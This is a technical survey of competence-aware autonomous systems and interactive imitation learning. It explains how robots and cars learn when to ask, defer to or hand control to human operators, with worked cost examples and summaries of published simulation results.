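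The other reason is the agent's ignorance. A consistent operator would accept a given manoeuvre nearly always or almost never, so a value such as *p* = 0.5 usually means that the agent has not yet learned which, or that its model lacks a feature the operator is using. Once the agent knows the operator's rules, *p* moves close to 0 or 1 and the agent has little left to ask. In the 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues wrote the simulated operators' rules so that the best level for an agent that knew them perfectly was always either human control or unsupervised autonomy. Asking and supervision were stages on the way to one of these two levels. This pattern depends on the costs and the operator, and they do not expect it in every domain. A real operator might want to approve or reject some actions for as long as the robot is in service.

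The expected costs in the table also omit the value of learning. They cover a single decision, but an answer today may make many later questions unnecessary. Basich and colleagues handle this with a separate exploration rule, under which the agent sometimes tries a neighbouring level.

### Avoiding the question

Because the planner adds up costs all the way to the goal, it can choose a route that avoids the difficult decision. If one crossing needs human control at a cost of 10 and a detour adds only 6, the robot takes the detour. The delivery robot sometimes learned to go round a car park when the crossings on its direct route had poor visibility. In the Amherst simulation, the car's routes shifted away from the town centre and the university campus, where it met many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

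A detour spares the operator but delays the parcel. The designers have to combine the domain cost, the cost of autonomy and the human cost into a single number, most simply with a weighted sum, and the weights they choose determine how much delay is acceptable. In the example, doubling the weight on human cost would make a detour of up to 20 worthwhile, so the robot would take much longer routes to avoid bothering the operator.

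### Choosing the initial permissions

Before the system has received any feedback, its designers have to fill in the autonomy profile themselves. If they allow exactly one level for each action in each state, planning is as simple as it is without levels, but a poor choice could permanently rule out the best policy. If they allow every level everywhere, the best policy is available from the start, but the planner has far more policies to search. For a task with ten decisions, two permitted levels at each give 1,024 ways of assigning levels, and four give more than a million. Allowing every level also means the system might act alone where it should not.

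Basich and colleagues recommend a middle course, with tight restrictions where a failure would be serious and looser ones elsewhere. A car might start with few permissions near pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large junctions. The Amherst car's initial permissions followed this pattern.

The right permissions can change during a manoeuvre. For the overtaking car in the 2020 simulation, κ changed from {0, 1} behind the obstacle to {0, 2} in the oncoming lane. Supervision replaced asking because the car could not safely wait in that lane for an answer. It might also be unable to return to its own lane, because a vehicle behind it may have moved into the gap.

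The car therefore has to ask while it still has time to wait for an answer. The operator's approval covers only the move into the lane, and from then on the car relies on the operator to override in time. The planner accounts for this by including the supervised driving that follows, and any override along the way, in the expected cost of pulling out. If it predicts that the operator will take over halfway past the obstacle, it may be better for the car to hand over before it starts.

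This advice works only for situations the designers can describe. The profile assigns permissions to states in the agent's model, and an unfamiliar scene receives the permissions of whatever state the agent mistakes it for. A car that represents an approaching ambulance as ordinary traffic will apply its permissions for ordinary traffic. A profile limits the damage only if the designers were cautious even about states that looked safe.

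### When the operator can be wrong

The calculation for the Amherst car includes no penalty for a mistaken refusal and assumes that a human who takes control completes the manoeuvre. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning that deals mostly with classification, explicitly accounts for the human's errors. A model receives a case, such as an X-ray image, and either predicts the answer or passes the case to an expert, whose answer is final.

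Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the standard way to score a model that can defer to an expert. If the model keeps the case, it loses 1 point for a wrong answer. If it defers, it loses δ points for asking, plus 1 point if the expert is wrong. To minimize its expected loss, the model should defer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the expert's by more than δ.

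The next table applies the rule to three invented cases, with a query cost of 0.05.

| Case | Agent's chance of error | Operator's chance of error | Expected loss if the agent defers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred image, which the operator sees on a screen | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | Keep the decision |
| A clear image of an object missing from the training data | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Defer |
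| A familiar object in good light | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Keep the decision |

The agent is least certain about the blurred image, but asking about it would be slightly worse than not asking, because the operator sees the same blurred image and the question interrupts them. The agent is more confident about the unfamiliar object, but the operator can help identify it. If the agent decided when to ask based only on its uncertainty, it would send the operator the blurred image first.

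Some systems use only the agent's uncertainty. Chow's rule, from 1970, withholds an answer whenever the risk of error exceeds a fixed threshold. This is the best policy for a single decision if passing a case on always carries the same penalty. It goes wrong when the operator is much better at some cases than at others. To correct for this, designers need examples of the operator's decisions to estimate how often the operator errs on each kind of case.

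The rule also allows only two choices, and both are poor for the blurred image. A robot could instead move closer and take another picture. Lin and colleagues make the same point about language-model agents, which should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, search or defer when a fact is missing, and repeat the query or run an independent check when a tool is unreliable. A single uncertainty score does not show which of these cases applies.

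To decide whether to ask a human, an agent needs to know how harmful an error would be, even if it has a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance of failure. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, but it can't recall an email sent to the wrong recipient. Suppose the chance of error is 10 per cent in both cases. On a common scale of harm, opening the wrong file counts as 1, misdirecting an email as 100, and asking a question that would prevent the error as 2. The expected harm of acting without asking is 0.1 for the file and 10 for the email, so the agent should ask only about the email.

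Lin and colleagues define the *intervention advantage* as the expected benefit of intervening now minus the expected benefit of carrying on. In symbols, *A* = E[*U* | intervene, *h*] − E[*U* | continue, *h*], where *U* measures how well the task turns out and *h* is everything that has happened so far. If *U* does not already include the downsides of intervening, the advantage has to outweigh them. The advantage is hard to estimate because the agent has to predict two futures, only one of which will happen. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have not yet agreed on standard ways to estimate it or test the estimates.

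Whenever it plans, a competence-aware system uses its feedback profile and transition functions to make a comparable prediction for every level of autonomy. It improves on the standard deferral rule by accounting for consequences several steps ahead. The human transition function could also represent an operator who makes mistakes when taking over, but the published driving simulations do not use it that way.

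### Keeping the decision and asking for information

Deferral also cannot combine what the agent and the human each know, because only one of them answers. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised example. Suppose patients fall into four equally common groups, defined by two yes-or-no facts. A hospital's software can read the first fact from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor can learn the second by talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four groups to two but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. Letting the software decide who answers does not improve on this, but a system that combines both facts is right every time.

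The 50 per cent limit on accuracy depends on the doctor guessing at random. If the doctor always guessed "yes" for the missing fact, the software could hand over exactly the patients for whom "yes" was correct. Accuracy would then rise to 75 per cent, well below what is possible with both facts.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose *learning to ask*, in which the machine uses the human's response as an extra input. This is clarification, since the machine still makes the prediction. The system has a standard model, which uses only the machine's data, and an enriched model, which also uses the human's feedback. That feedback can be the expert's opinion about the answer, how sure the expert is, or a new fact such as a test result. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's answer.

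The system has to decide whether to ask before it knows what the human will say, so it compares the standard model's expected loss with the enriched model's expected loss, averaged over the possible responses. Pugnana and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is limited, the best policy is to ask when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold, which rises as fewer questions are allowed. If a hospital can ask about only 20 of every 100 patients, the system should ask about the 20 for whom it expects the largest improvement, leaving out any for whom it expects none.

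The researchers tested the idea on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had examined each image for four conditions, including fractures and collapsed lungs, and the task was to decide whether the patient was free of all four. The researchers simulated an expert by drawing a verdict on each condition at random, in proportion to the physicians' votes. If two of three physicians had reported a fracture, the simulated expert had a two-thirds chance of reporting one.

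When the enriched model received only this expert's overall verdict, healthy or not, it did no better than deferral. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it beat deferral by up to about 5 per cent. The gain was largest when the system asked about 90 per cent of the images. The system outperformed both the simulated expert and the machine alone only when it asked about at least 95 per cent, so it would save doctors little time.

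The comparison also favours learning to ask, because its enriched model received the pooled opinions of several physicians while the deferral system received one simulated verdict. Some of the gain may come from the extra information, regardless of how it was combined. The result supports asking richer questions, but it is weaker evidence that the machine should make the final decision.

The experiments also showed that a penalty for asking questions can affect how well a machine learns to act alone. In one version, Pugnana and colleagues trained the enriched model first, then trained the standard model together with the rule for asking. Without a penalty, the system relied too heavily on the enriched model, and the standard model learned poorly. A penalty of 0.2 per question during training raised accuracy by as much as 16 per cent when the machine had to handle 90 per cent of the images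 without help. When the researchers trained all the parts together, accuracy fell slightly with the penalty.

Both versions decide when to ask but always request the same kind of information. A robot at a closed door would also have to choose between "May I open this?" and "Does it open inwards?". Pugnana and colleagues leave that choice to future research.

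## How does the answer change the agent's model?

A competence-aware system treats every response from the operator as a labelled example. Suppose the simulated Amherst car drives straight across a junction under supervision and the driver leaves the controls alone. The system stores the state (pedestrians, blocked views, number of other vehicles), the action, the level of autonomy, the previous level, and the signal, in this case silence. It then re-estimates the feedback profile from all stored examples and plans again with the new probabilities. It also occasionally considers requesting a level of autonomy that its profile does not yet allow.

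### From one answer to a new plan

Basich and colleagues start the feedback profile with every possible signal equally likely. A supervised crossing has two possible signals, override and silence, so a simple method is to start the count at one for each. After *n* crossings with *k* overrides, the estimated chance of an override is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The table combines this estimate with the costs from the Amherst simulation, 1 for supervision and 10 more for an override.

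| Supervised crossings | Overrides | Estimated chance of an override | Expected cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 33% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 25% | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 14% | 2.4 |

Suppose a detour around the junction adds a cost of 5. Before any feedback, supervision at the junction has a cost of 6.0, so the planner chooses the detour. One silent crossing, perhaps on a trip that has no detour, lowers the cost of supervision to 4.3, and the planner next chooses the route through the junction. If the human then overrides the car on the sixth crossing, the estimate takes six more silent crossings to recover.

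The published system trained a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of keeping a separate count for each junction. An override at one junction therefore also raised the predicted chance of an override at similar ones. This speeds up learning, but it can also extend a permission to situations where it shouldn't apply, so Basich and colleagues restricted it in the 2020 overtaking simulation. Approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not affect the predictions for any other distance, although the car could apply what it learned on one single-lane road to others.

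After an override, the system also updates the human transition function, its estimate of where the car will end up when a human takes over.

### The agent's skills stay the same

The operator's answer does not improve the car's driving, because the domain model, which predicts the results of the agent's own actions, stays as the designers wrote it. If an operator approves a push on a pull-only door and the door stays shut, the system records the approval but does not change its estimate of the chance that a push will open the door.

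Basich and colleagues chose this deliberately. They assume that the domain model is accurate enough wherever the operator allows the agent to act alone, and that the operator will stop any action the agent can't perform, so the agent only has to learn where the boundary lies. But if the operator is too permissive, the agent will learn the wrong boundary and won't correct it from its own failures.

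### Gated exploration

An agent that used only its permitted levels could never find out that a higher one would be acceptable. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, usually handles this with *exploration*, occasionally trying something other than the current best choice. For a car, trying unsupervised driving at random could be disastrous. Basich and colleagues instead use *gated exploration*, in which the agent needs a human's permission before it tries a level that its autonomy profile forbids.

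The software picks a level at random from those already in the profile and those next to them in the ordering, strongly favouring levels with lower expected costs. After five silent crossings, the costs for the Amherst car are about 0 for unsupervised driving, 2.4 for supervision, 3.5 for asking (with no answers yet, the estimated chance of a refusal is still one half) and 10 for human control. Under the basic formula, each level's chance is proportional to e^(−cost), so the software would pick unsupervised driving about 90 per cent of the time. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers evened out these odds by raising a level's chance each time the software passed it over.

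If the chosen level is already in the profile, nothing changes. Otherwise the agent asks the operator, and a "yes" adds the level to the profile for that state and action. For example, a car might ask permission to overtake unsupervised from now on in daylight, with clear visibility and little traffic. An approval at the verified level, by contrast, covers only one action on one occasion.

Basich and colleagues prove that gated exploration keeps a system *level-safe*, meaning that its profile never contains a level the operator would not allow. This holds as long as the initial profile contains no such level, because the operator approves every addition.

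Level-safety is a limited guarantee because a level counts as allowed if the operator would permit it with any probability above zero, including by mistake. Under the published rule, the agent records nothing after a refusal, so it can repeat its request later. If an operator wrongly says "yes" to 1 per cent of such requests, the chance of at least one mistaken permission after 100 requests is 63 per cent. The rule also has no step for removing a level. If the operator permits supervised driving by mistake, overrides would eventually teach the agent that it is a poor choice. But unsupervised driving may produce no overrides, so a mistaken permission for it could last indefinitely. Designers could reduce the risk by limiting repeated requests and making permissions expire. Level-safety also does not cover whether a permitted action will cause irreversible harm, which needs a different kind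 of guarantee.

### The convergence theorem

A system is *level-optimal* in a state if it acts there at its competence, the lowest-cost level for an agent that fully knows how the operator responds. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system using gated exploration will become level-optimal in every state as the number of signals grows without limit, whatever feedback profile it starts with. The theorem has three conditions:

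- The system keeps receiving feedback on every combination of state and action.
- The operator's responses follow fixed probabilities, or eventually settle into them.
- A chain of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the operator, connects the initial profile to the best level.

The proof first uses the law of large numbers. With enough signals, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, and another answer becomes less and less likely to change the plan. In the table above, an override on the sixth crossing raises the cost of supervision from 2.4 to 3.5, still far below 10, so the car would not switch to human control. When the expected value of another answer is close to zero everywhere, the system stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level in its profile.

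By then, the best level must be in the profile. According to the published proof, exploration always has some chance of reaching that level. This guarantees success only if the agent keeps exploring for long enough. An agent that stops too early could remain one level too low.

The first condition fails when the agent never enters a state or stops getting signals there. Gated exploration varies the level of autonomy but not the route, so a car that begins with a detour may never learn that the junction was fine. Full human control produces no signals either. Under the counting rule above, supervision scores worse than human control after nine overrides in a row. The car then hands over at that junction every time, and the operator has no chance to show that they have changed their mind.

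Operators change their minds, which threatens the second condition. They may come to trust the machine, or a new operator may take over. Basich and colleagues expect responses to settle as people get used to a system, provided its abilities stay fixed, and they suggest a training period to speed this up. But an estimate based on simple counting adjusts slowly. With no early overrides, the car needs five crossings without an override to bring the estimated chance of one below 15 per cent. If a nervous driver overrides the first five crossings, the car then needs 34 without an override.

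The third condition can fail because of an operator's reasonable preferences. Suppose a caretaker is happy to approve a robot's requests, or to let it work alone at night, but refuses to stand and watch it. The best level is unsupervised autonomy, but the robot starts with verified autonomy and can reach the top level only through supervision, so it will keep asking for approval forever.

Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem doesn't give the number of signals the system will need. The only evidence on that number comes from simulations.

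### The campus robot and the Amherst car

The delivery robot in the 2020 study started with permission to act alone except at doors and crossings, where it had to ask a human or hand over control. The table shows the percentage of its actions at each level of autonomy as it repeated the same delivery.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
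| Supervised | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Human control | 12.5 | 25 | 18.2 | 12.5 |

By episode 150, unsupervised actions had replaced all the robot's requests for approval, so its operator no longer had to answer them. However, the share of its actions under human control rose and then only returned to its starting level. The expected cost of a delivery also rose sharply at first, then fell.

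The robot needed about 275 signals to become almost fully level-optimal in the states it could still reach on this delivery. Its level-optimality across the whole campus stayed at about 90 per cent because it had no reason to visit the rest. When Basich and colleagues drew a new start and destination at random for each delivery, campus-wide level-optimality came close to 100 per cent by the 450th delivery, with about 375 signals. The varied deliveries left the robot better prepared for new tasks, and took three times as many deliveries but only about 100 more signals.

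The car in the overtaking simulation reached almost 90 per cent with fewer than 60 signals. It then found a way past the obstacle using only unsupervised actions, so the signals stopped and it learned nothing more about the remaining states.

The 2022 navigation study compared four simulated drivers. Three had fixed consistencies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the proportion of the time they followed set rules instead of giving a random signal. The fourth began at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip, to represent someone learning what the car could do. With the 0.9 driver, fewer than 40 signals lowered both the expected and the average cost of a fixed route well below those of a car without a competence model. On random routes, the car became level-optimal in all reachable states with every driver, but it needed about twice as many signals from the 0.8 driver as from each of the other three.

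The simulation's rules may explain why a consistency of 0.8 slowed learning so much. A supervised action has two possible signals, so a driver who responds at random 20 per cent of the time will override 10 per cent of acceptable manoeuvres. The simulation allowed unsupervised driving only where the likelihood of an override was below 15 per cent. Because 10 per cent is close to that limit, the car needs many examples to tell an acceptable manoeuvre with a few random overrides from a doubtful one. At a consistency of 0.7, the driver would override 15 per cent of acceptable manoeuvres, and the car might never be allowed to perform them unsupervised. For overtaking, the researchers lowered the limit to 5 per cent, and the car needed slightly more than 100 signals.

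The comparison car was easy to outperform because it always drove under supervision and learned nothing from overrides, so its driver had to keep intervening at the same rate. A much simpler program that remembered where the driver had taken over might also have done better.

These experiments used simulated operators, and the 2022 study also simulated the permissions for gated exploration. Basich and colleagues report only preliminary internal tests on a prototype vehicle, in which drivers responded to features that the model did not include. They concluded from these tests that it is hard to specify a complete model for real roads. The signal counts therefore show that the method can learn a fixed set of rules quickly, but not how long it would take to learn a real person's judgement.

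### When the answer is a demonstration

In *imitation learning*, a robot learns a policy from recorded examples of a human doing the task. A small mistake can take it into a state the human never visited, where it has no example to copy. To fill such gaps, *interactive* imitation learning has a human take control when the robot struggles, then retrains the robot on what the human did. At the pull-only door, a takeover would teach this robot to pull.

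Retraining a robot to pull a door open wouldn't teach it whether the people inside want it to come in. A competence-aware system can learn that from refusals, but it never learns to pull the door. A designer could combine the two methods, but retraining would change the robot's abilities, and a sensible operator would then change their answers. The feedback profile, which predicts those answers, would be out of date after each update.

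Some interactive methods, such as HG-DAgger, are *human-gated*, meaning the human watches all the time and decides when to step in. In *robot-gated* methods, the robot requests the takeover, so one person can look after several robots or do other work in between.

### ThriftyDAgger

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robot-gated method that works within a budget of human interventions. The robot asks a human to take over if its state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by comparing the actions proposed by an ensemble of policies. A separate network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, giving less weight to later success, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The robot needs both measures because a familiar state can still be difficult, such as when it must fit a ring over a peg.

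The supervisor sets a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. If the budget is 1 per cent, the software sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk so that 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed each one. Total requests can therefore reach 2 per cent of steps. In the main simulation, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, which together is nearly double the budget.

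The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's own and the estimated risk is below its median for the states visited so far. The rule for returning control is stricter than the rule for requesting help, so that control does not pass back and forth. After each attempt at the task, the software retrains the policy on all the human's actions so far and updates the risk estimate.

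In that simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method began with 30 human demonstrations. The table shows the training results, averaged over successful attempts only, and the success rate without human help after training.

| Method | Who starts the takeover | Takeovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | – | 24% |
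| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the human's. ThriftyDAgger had the highest success rate, but this fell to 49 per cent without either the novelty or the risk trigger. ThriftyDAgger completed all 20 trials when a human was available to help after training.

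However, ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. Whether it saved the human any effort depends on how disruptive each takeover is. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the average length of a takeover. By that formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if the switching delay was more than about 52 time steps, and a whole attempt lasted at most 175.

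The researchers also tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. The participants also intervened less often, 7.9 times instead of 10. The group was small, but this is stronger evidence about human operators than the tests of competence-aware systems provide, because those tests used simulated operators.

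A real surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded without human help in 12 of 15 trials when trained with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 when trained with HG-DAgger, a difference too small to show which method is better. When trained only on the initial demonstrations, it never succeeded.

### Later ways of deciding when to ask

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. The budget also means that a robot will still request help after it has mastered its task, because some states will always be in the top 1 per cent for novelty or risk.

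*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents AIM, a method meant to make a robot request help less often as it improves. AIM trains a network to predict when a human would intervene. The target score is +1 for the robot's current action where it differs substantially from the human's, and −1 for the human's own action. As the robot learns to copy the human, fewer of its actions have a target of +1. The training also carries high scores back to earlier states, so that the robot can request help before it makes a mistake.

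In a driving simulator, after 2,000 steps with an expert, AIM succeeded 82 per cent of the time and ThriftyDAgger 58 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the expert. AIM involved the expert in slightly more of the steps than ThriftyDAgger did, 24 per cent compared with 21 per cent. AIM clearly saved expert time in a simpler task, where an agent had to find its way through four rooms. It succeeded 63 per cent of the time after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42 per cent of the time after 2,000. The experts were trained neural networks that could respond at any moment, so the study does not show how well AIM would predict a person's interventions.

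Both methods have to update their triggers as the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids these updates by monitoring the task instead of the policy. A general-purpose model receives the camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the marker in the cup", and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot requests a takeover when progress drops sharply over a short period, for example because it lets go of an object, or stalls over a longer one, for example because it repeatedly misses its grasp. The same settings can be used for different tasks.

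Li and colleagues tested how well the trigger detected failures on four simulated tasks. They scored each method by averaging the share of failed attempts that set off the trigger and the share of successful attempts that did not. At its best setting for each task, Reward-DAgger scored at least 0.96, higher than ThriftyDAgger and four other methods. They then used one group of settings, chosen in simulation, on a real robot arm with a human operator. Across the simulated and real tasks, the robots succeeded without help more often as training progressed, and Reward-DAgger beat the alternatives in most comparisons.

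A decline in progress, however, becomes visible only after something has started to go wrong. This is acceptable when the robot has dropped a marker that a human can pick up, but too late when it has dropped a glass. ThriftyDAgger detected failures less accurately in these tests, but its risk estimate and AIM's predicted interventions can both prompt a request while the robot is still holding the glass.

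## What if the operator's answers seem inconsistent?

Suppose a delivery robot asked 40 times whether it may open a closed door, and received 20 approvals and 20 refusals. More questions of the same kind won't help, because the estimated chance of approval will settle at one half. The operator may be answering carelessly or responding to something missing from the robot's model, such as the weight of the door. The answers may also come from two people who disagree, or from one person who has changed their mind.

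To distinguish these causes, the robot has to sort the answers in different ways.

| Cause | What sorting reveals | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The operator errs at random | Approvals and refusals stay mixed in every grouping | A more careful operator |
| The model lacks a feature | Approvals for light doors, refusals for heavy ones | Adding door weight to the model |
| The operator has changed | Approvals before a certain date or from one person, refusals after it or from another | Recording who answered and when |

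Occasional slips rarely produce an even split. With an error rate of 5 per cent, about 38 of the 40 answers would agree. Unless the operator is guessing, an even split therefore suggests that the model is missing something or that the operator has changed. In Basich and colleagues' version of this example, every answer becomes predictable once the robot's model includes the size of the door.

Real drivers' responses can be much harder to explain. Basich and colleagues compared the overrides of two safety drivers in their prototype car with 11 features in the car's model. One feature's correlation with a certain type of override was −0.15 for the first driver and +0.26 for the second, so a model fitted to one driver would mislead the car about the other. Basich and colleagues state that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, but their figures include one of −0.55 for the second driver.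 Even that feature would account for only about 30 per cent of the variation in one type of override. The rest could come from missing features, combinations of features or chance.

### Iterative state space refinement

*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding missing features. The method divides the features available to the robot into active ones, which the planner uses, and inactive ones, which the robot records but the planner ignores. Door weight might start as inactive, and the method would make it active only if it helps to predict the operator's answers.

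The system first finds states in which it can't predict any signal confidently. It calls a state *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, no signal has an estimated probability above 1 − δ. Designers choose δ, which must be larger than the operator's error rate. With a δ of 0.1, the system flags the closed door because neither approval nor refusal has a probability above 90 per cent. If δ were 0.02 and the operator's error rate 5 per cent, the threshold would be 98 per cent but only 95 per cent of the operator's answers would be correct, so the system would keep looking for features that don't exist.

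Next, the system excludes states with too little data. The 2020 version required at least 30 answers. The 2022 version instead calculates how likely the recorded answers would be if one signal were correct and the operator gave it at their usual rate. If the operator errs 5 per cent of the time, two answers would include one approval and one refusal about 10 per cent of the time, so the disagreement may be due to chance. Ten answers would split five and five only about six times in 100,000, so the system can reasonably look for another explanation.

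The system then picks one of the remaining states at random and splits the stored answers into a training set and a validation set. It uses the training set to select, as candidates, the inactive features most closely related to the operator's signals in that state. A candidate can be a group of features, because some features are informative only in combination.

The system trains a new feedback profile with each candidate included and tests it on the validation set. The 2022 version scores the profile's predictions with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for those no better than guessing. It adds the best candidate if its score is positive and at least 0.2 above the current profile's. This margin keeps out features that would enlarge the planning problem for little benefit.

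Once the robot has added door weight, "closed door" becomes several states, such as "light closed door" and "heavy closed door". The robot recalculates its predictions from the answers it already has, so the operator doesn't have to answer anything again. It can then repeat the process for another indiscriminate state.

### When refinement can find the missing feature

The most important assumption is that the robot already senses the missing feature. If the operator refuses because they can hear a meeting behind the door, and the robot has no microphone, its inactive features may not explain the refusals. Basich and colleagues prove that every indiscriminate state will eventually disappear if the robot has access to all the features the operator uses, the operator is consistent, and feedback keeps arriving for every state and action. Without those features, the robot can still learn the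 best level of autonomy for its coarse description of the door, but that level may be low. For example, it might hand over at every closed door because half of them are heavy and it can't tell which.

The robot also has to encounter different values of the feature. In the 2020 campus simulation, a robot that repeated one delivery crossed the road at only one crosswalk. The visibility there never changed, so the robot could not learn that the operator cared about visibility.

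Refinement normally changes only the predictions about the operator, not the robot's model of its own actions. If the missing feature, such as whether a door is push or pull, also affects what the robot can do, the operator still has to stop the robot from trying doors it can't open. Basich and colleagues suggest that if this safeguard fails, developers could use the method to identify the feature and then correct the robot's model with a software update.

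### Tests with simulated operators

The campus robot initially modelled the traffic at crosswalks and whether each door was open or closed. Its simulated operator also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of each door, and whether it needed a push or a pull. Basich and colleagues added misleading clues, such as a building in which the colour of a door always matched its size. When the deliveries varied, the robot with refinement added only features the operator used, and became level-optimal in nearly all states. The standard system improved by only a few percentage points, and its costs remained much higher than it had predicted. Such a gap is a sign of a poor model, and designers could monitor it without knowing the operator's rules.

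The 2022 tests used driving simulations with operators who had different habits:

- "Cautious" took over in certain bad weather, such as snow, or rain at night.
- "Conscientious" took over when the car was holding up a vehicle behind it.
- "Rushed", who appeared only in the overtaking test, took over when the car waited too long or failed to go when it had priority.

The car could record the weather, the time of day, whether another vehicle was behind it and whether it had been waiting, but its planner initially ignored these. In the Amherst navigation test, refinement added only features that the operators used, and the car became level-optimal in all the states it visited. In the overtaking test, it reached or nearly reached this result with each of the three operators after fewer than 50 signals.

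Without refinement, the overtaking car learned to hand over control in much of the state space. With "Cautious", for example, handing over was right in snow but unnecessary on a clear day, and the car couldn't distinguish the two. Once it began handing over control, it received no more signals that could correct the mistake.

These results show that the method can pick the right features from a short list. A real car records far more features, and many irrelevant ones will match a driver's interventions by chance. Every simulated operator also used only features on the list, but the real safety drivers may have used others.

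### Modelling who is on duty

Refinement assumes that the operator is one person with fixed rules. If a strict operator works at night and a lenient one works during the day, refinement might add "night" to the model, and the predictions would be accurate until the two swapped shifts.

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) instead includes the operators in the model. The feedback profile of its contextual competence-aware system depends on who is on duty, that person's state (such as busy, tired or on a poor connection), and wider conditions such as the weather and how many other vehicles need help. The burden on the operator and the predicted result of a takeover depend on the same information. The model also predicts how the operators' states will change, so a delivery vehicle could plan to reach a difficult junction when someone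 suitable is likely to be free.

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that can travel over normal ground to a destination worth 10 or cross ice to one worth 100. An expert operator can steer it over the ice, but an apprentice will probably let it slide into the water, which the task prohibits. Each is on duty half the time. A standard competence-aware system averages the two operators' results, estimates that a takeover on the ice succeeds about half the time, and always chooses the destination worth 10. The contextual system crosses the ice when the expert is available, and asks for help only on the icy part. Before deductions, its average reward is 55.

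In a simulated test, a drone had to photograph four places with help from an operator who was sometimes busy with other drones. The contextual system became level-optimal in every state, while the standard system did so in only 78 per cent of them. The table shows a separate comparison in which the researchers gave each system full knowledge of its competence. The operator-selection system chose at each step whether the drone or the human should act, and both followed fixed plans.

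| System | Reward from the task | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard competence-aware system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Operator selection, with human costs | 228 | 52 | 175 |
| Contextual competence-aware system | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The contextual system earned the least reward from the task itself, but it had the best overall result because it needed far less from the operator. Its advantage therefore depends on how heavily the designers weight the operator's time.

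In a second simulation, a delivery vehicle could ask for help from a local operator, who was sometimes busy, or a distant one, whose connection was sometimes unstable. Both competence-aware systems eventually chose the best level of autonomy for every action when the weather and time of day stayed fixed. When these conditions varied, the standard system sometimes chose the best level for only 70 per cent of its actions, and it asked for help about twice as often as the contextual system. Across eight routes, the contextual system's average cost was 1 to 19 per cent lower.

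The convergence guarantee carries over to the contextual system, but the vehicle now needs enough feedback for each operator in each state. Three operators with three states each give 27 combinations, before counting the weather. Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the system always knows the operators' states. A dispatcher's software can record who is on duty and how good the connection is, but it can't directly observe tiredness or declining trust.

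### When the operator's reliability drifts

Recent work on learning to defer tries to infer such hidden changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites evidence of them from a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases in a sequence. For each new case, the network receives the image and whether the expert's most recently checked answer was correct. It then either classifies the image itself or defers to the expert. It defers more often when the expert is doing well and less often when the expert tires.

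The researchers tested this on small images of animals and vehicles, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The network raised overall accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

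Most of the improvement came from learning in advance when each expert's performance tended to decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added at most 0.58 points in the reported tests. These results therefore support the method better for regular fatigue than for an unexpected change.

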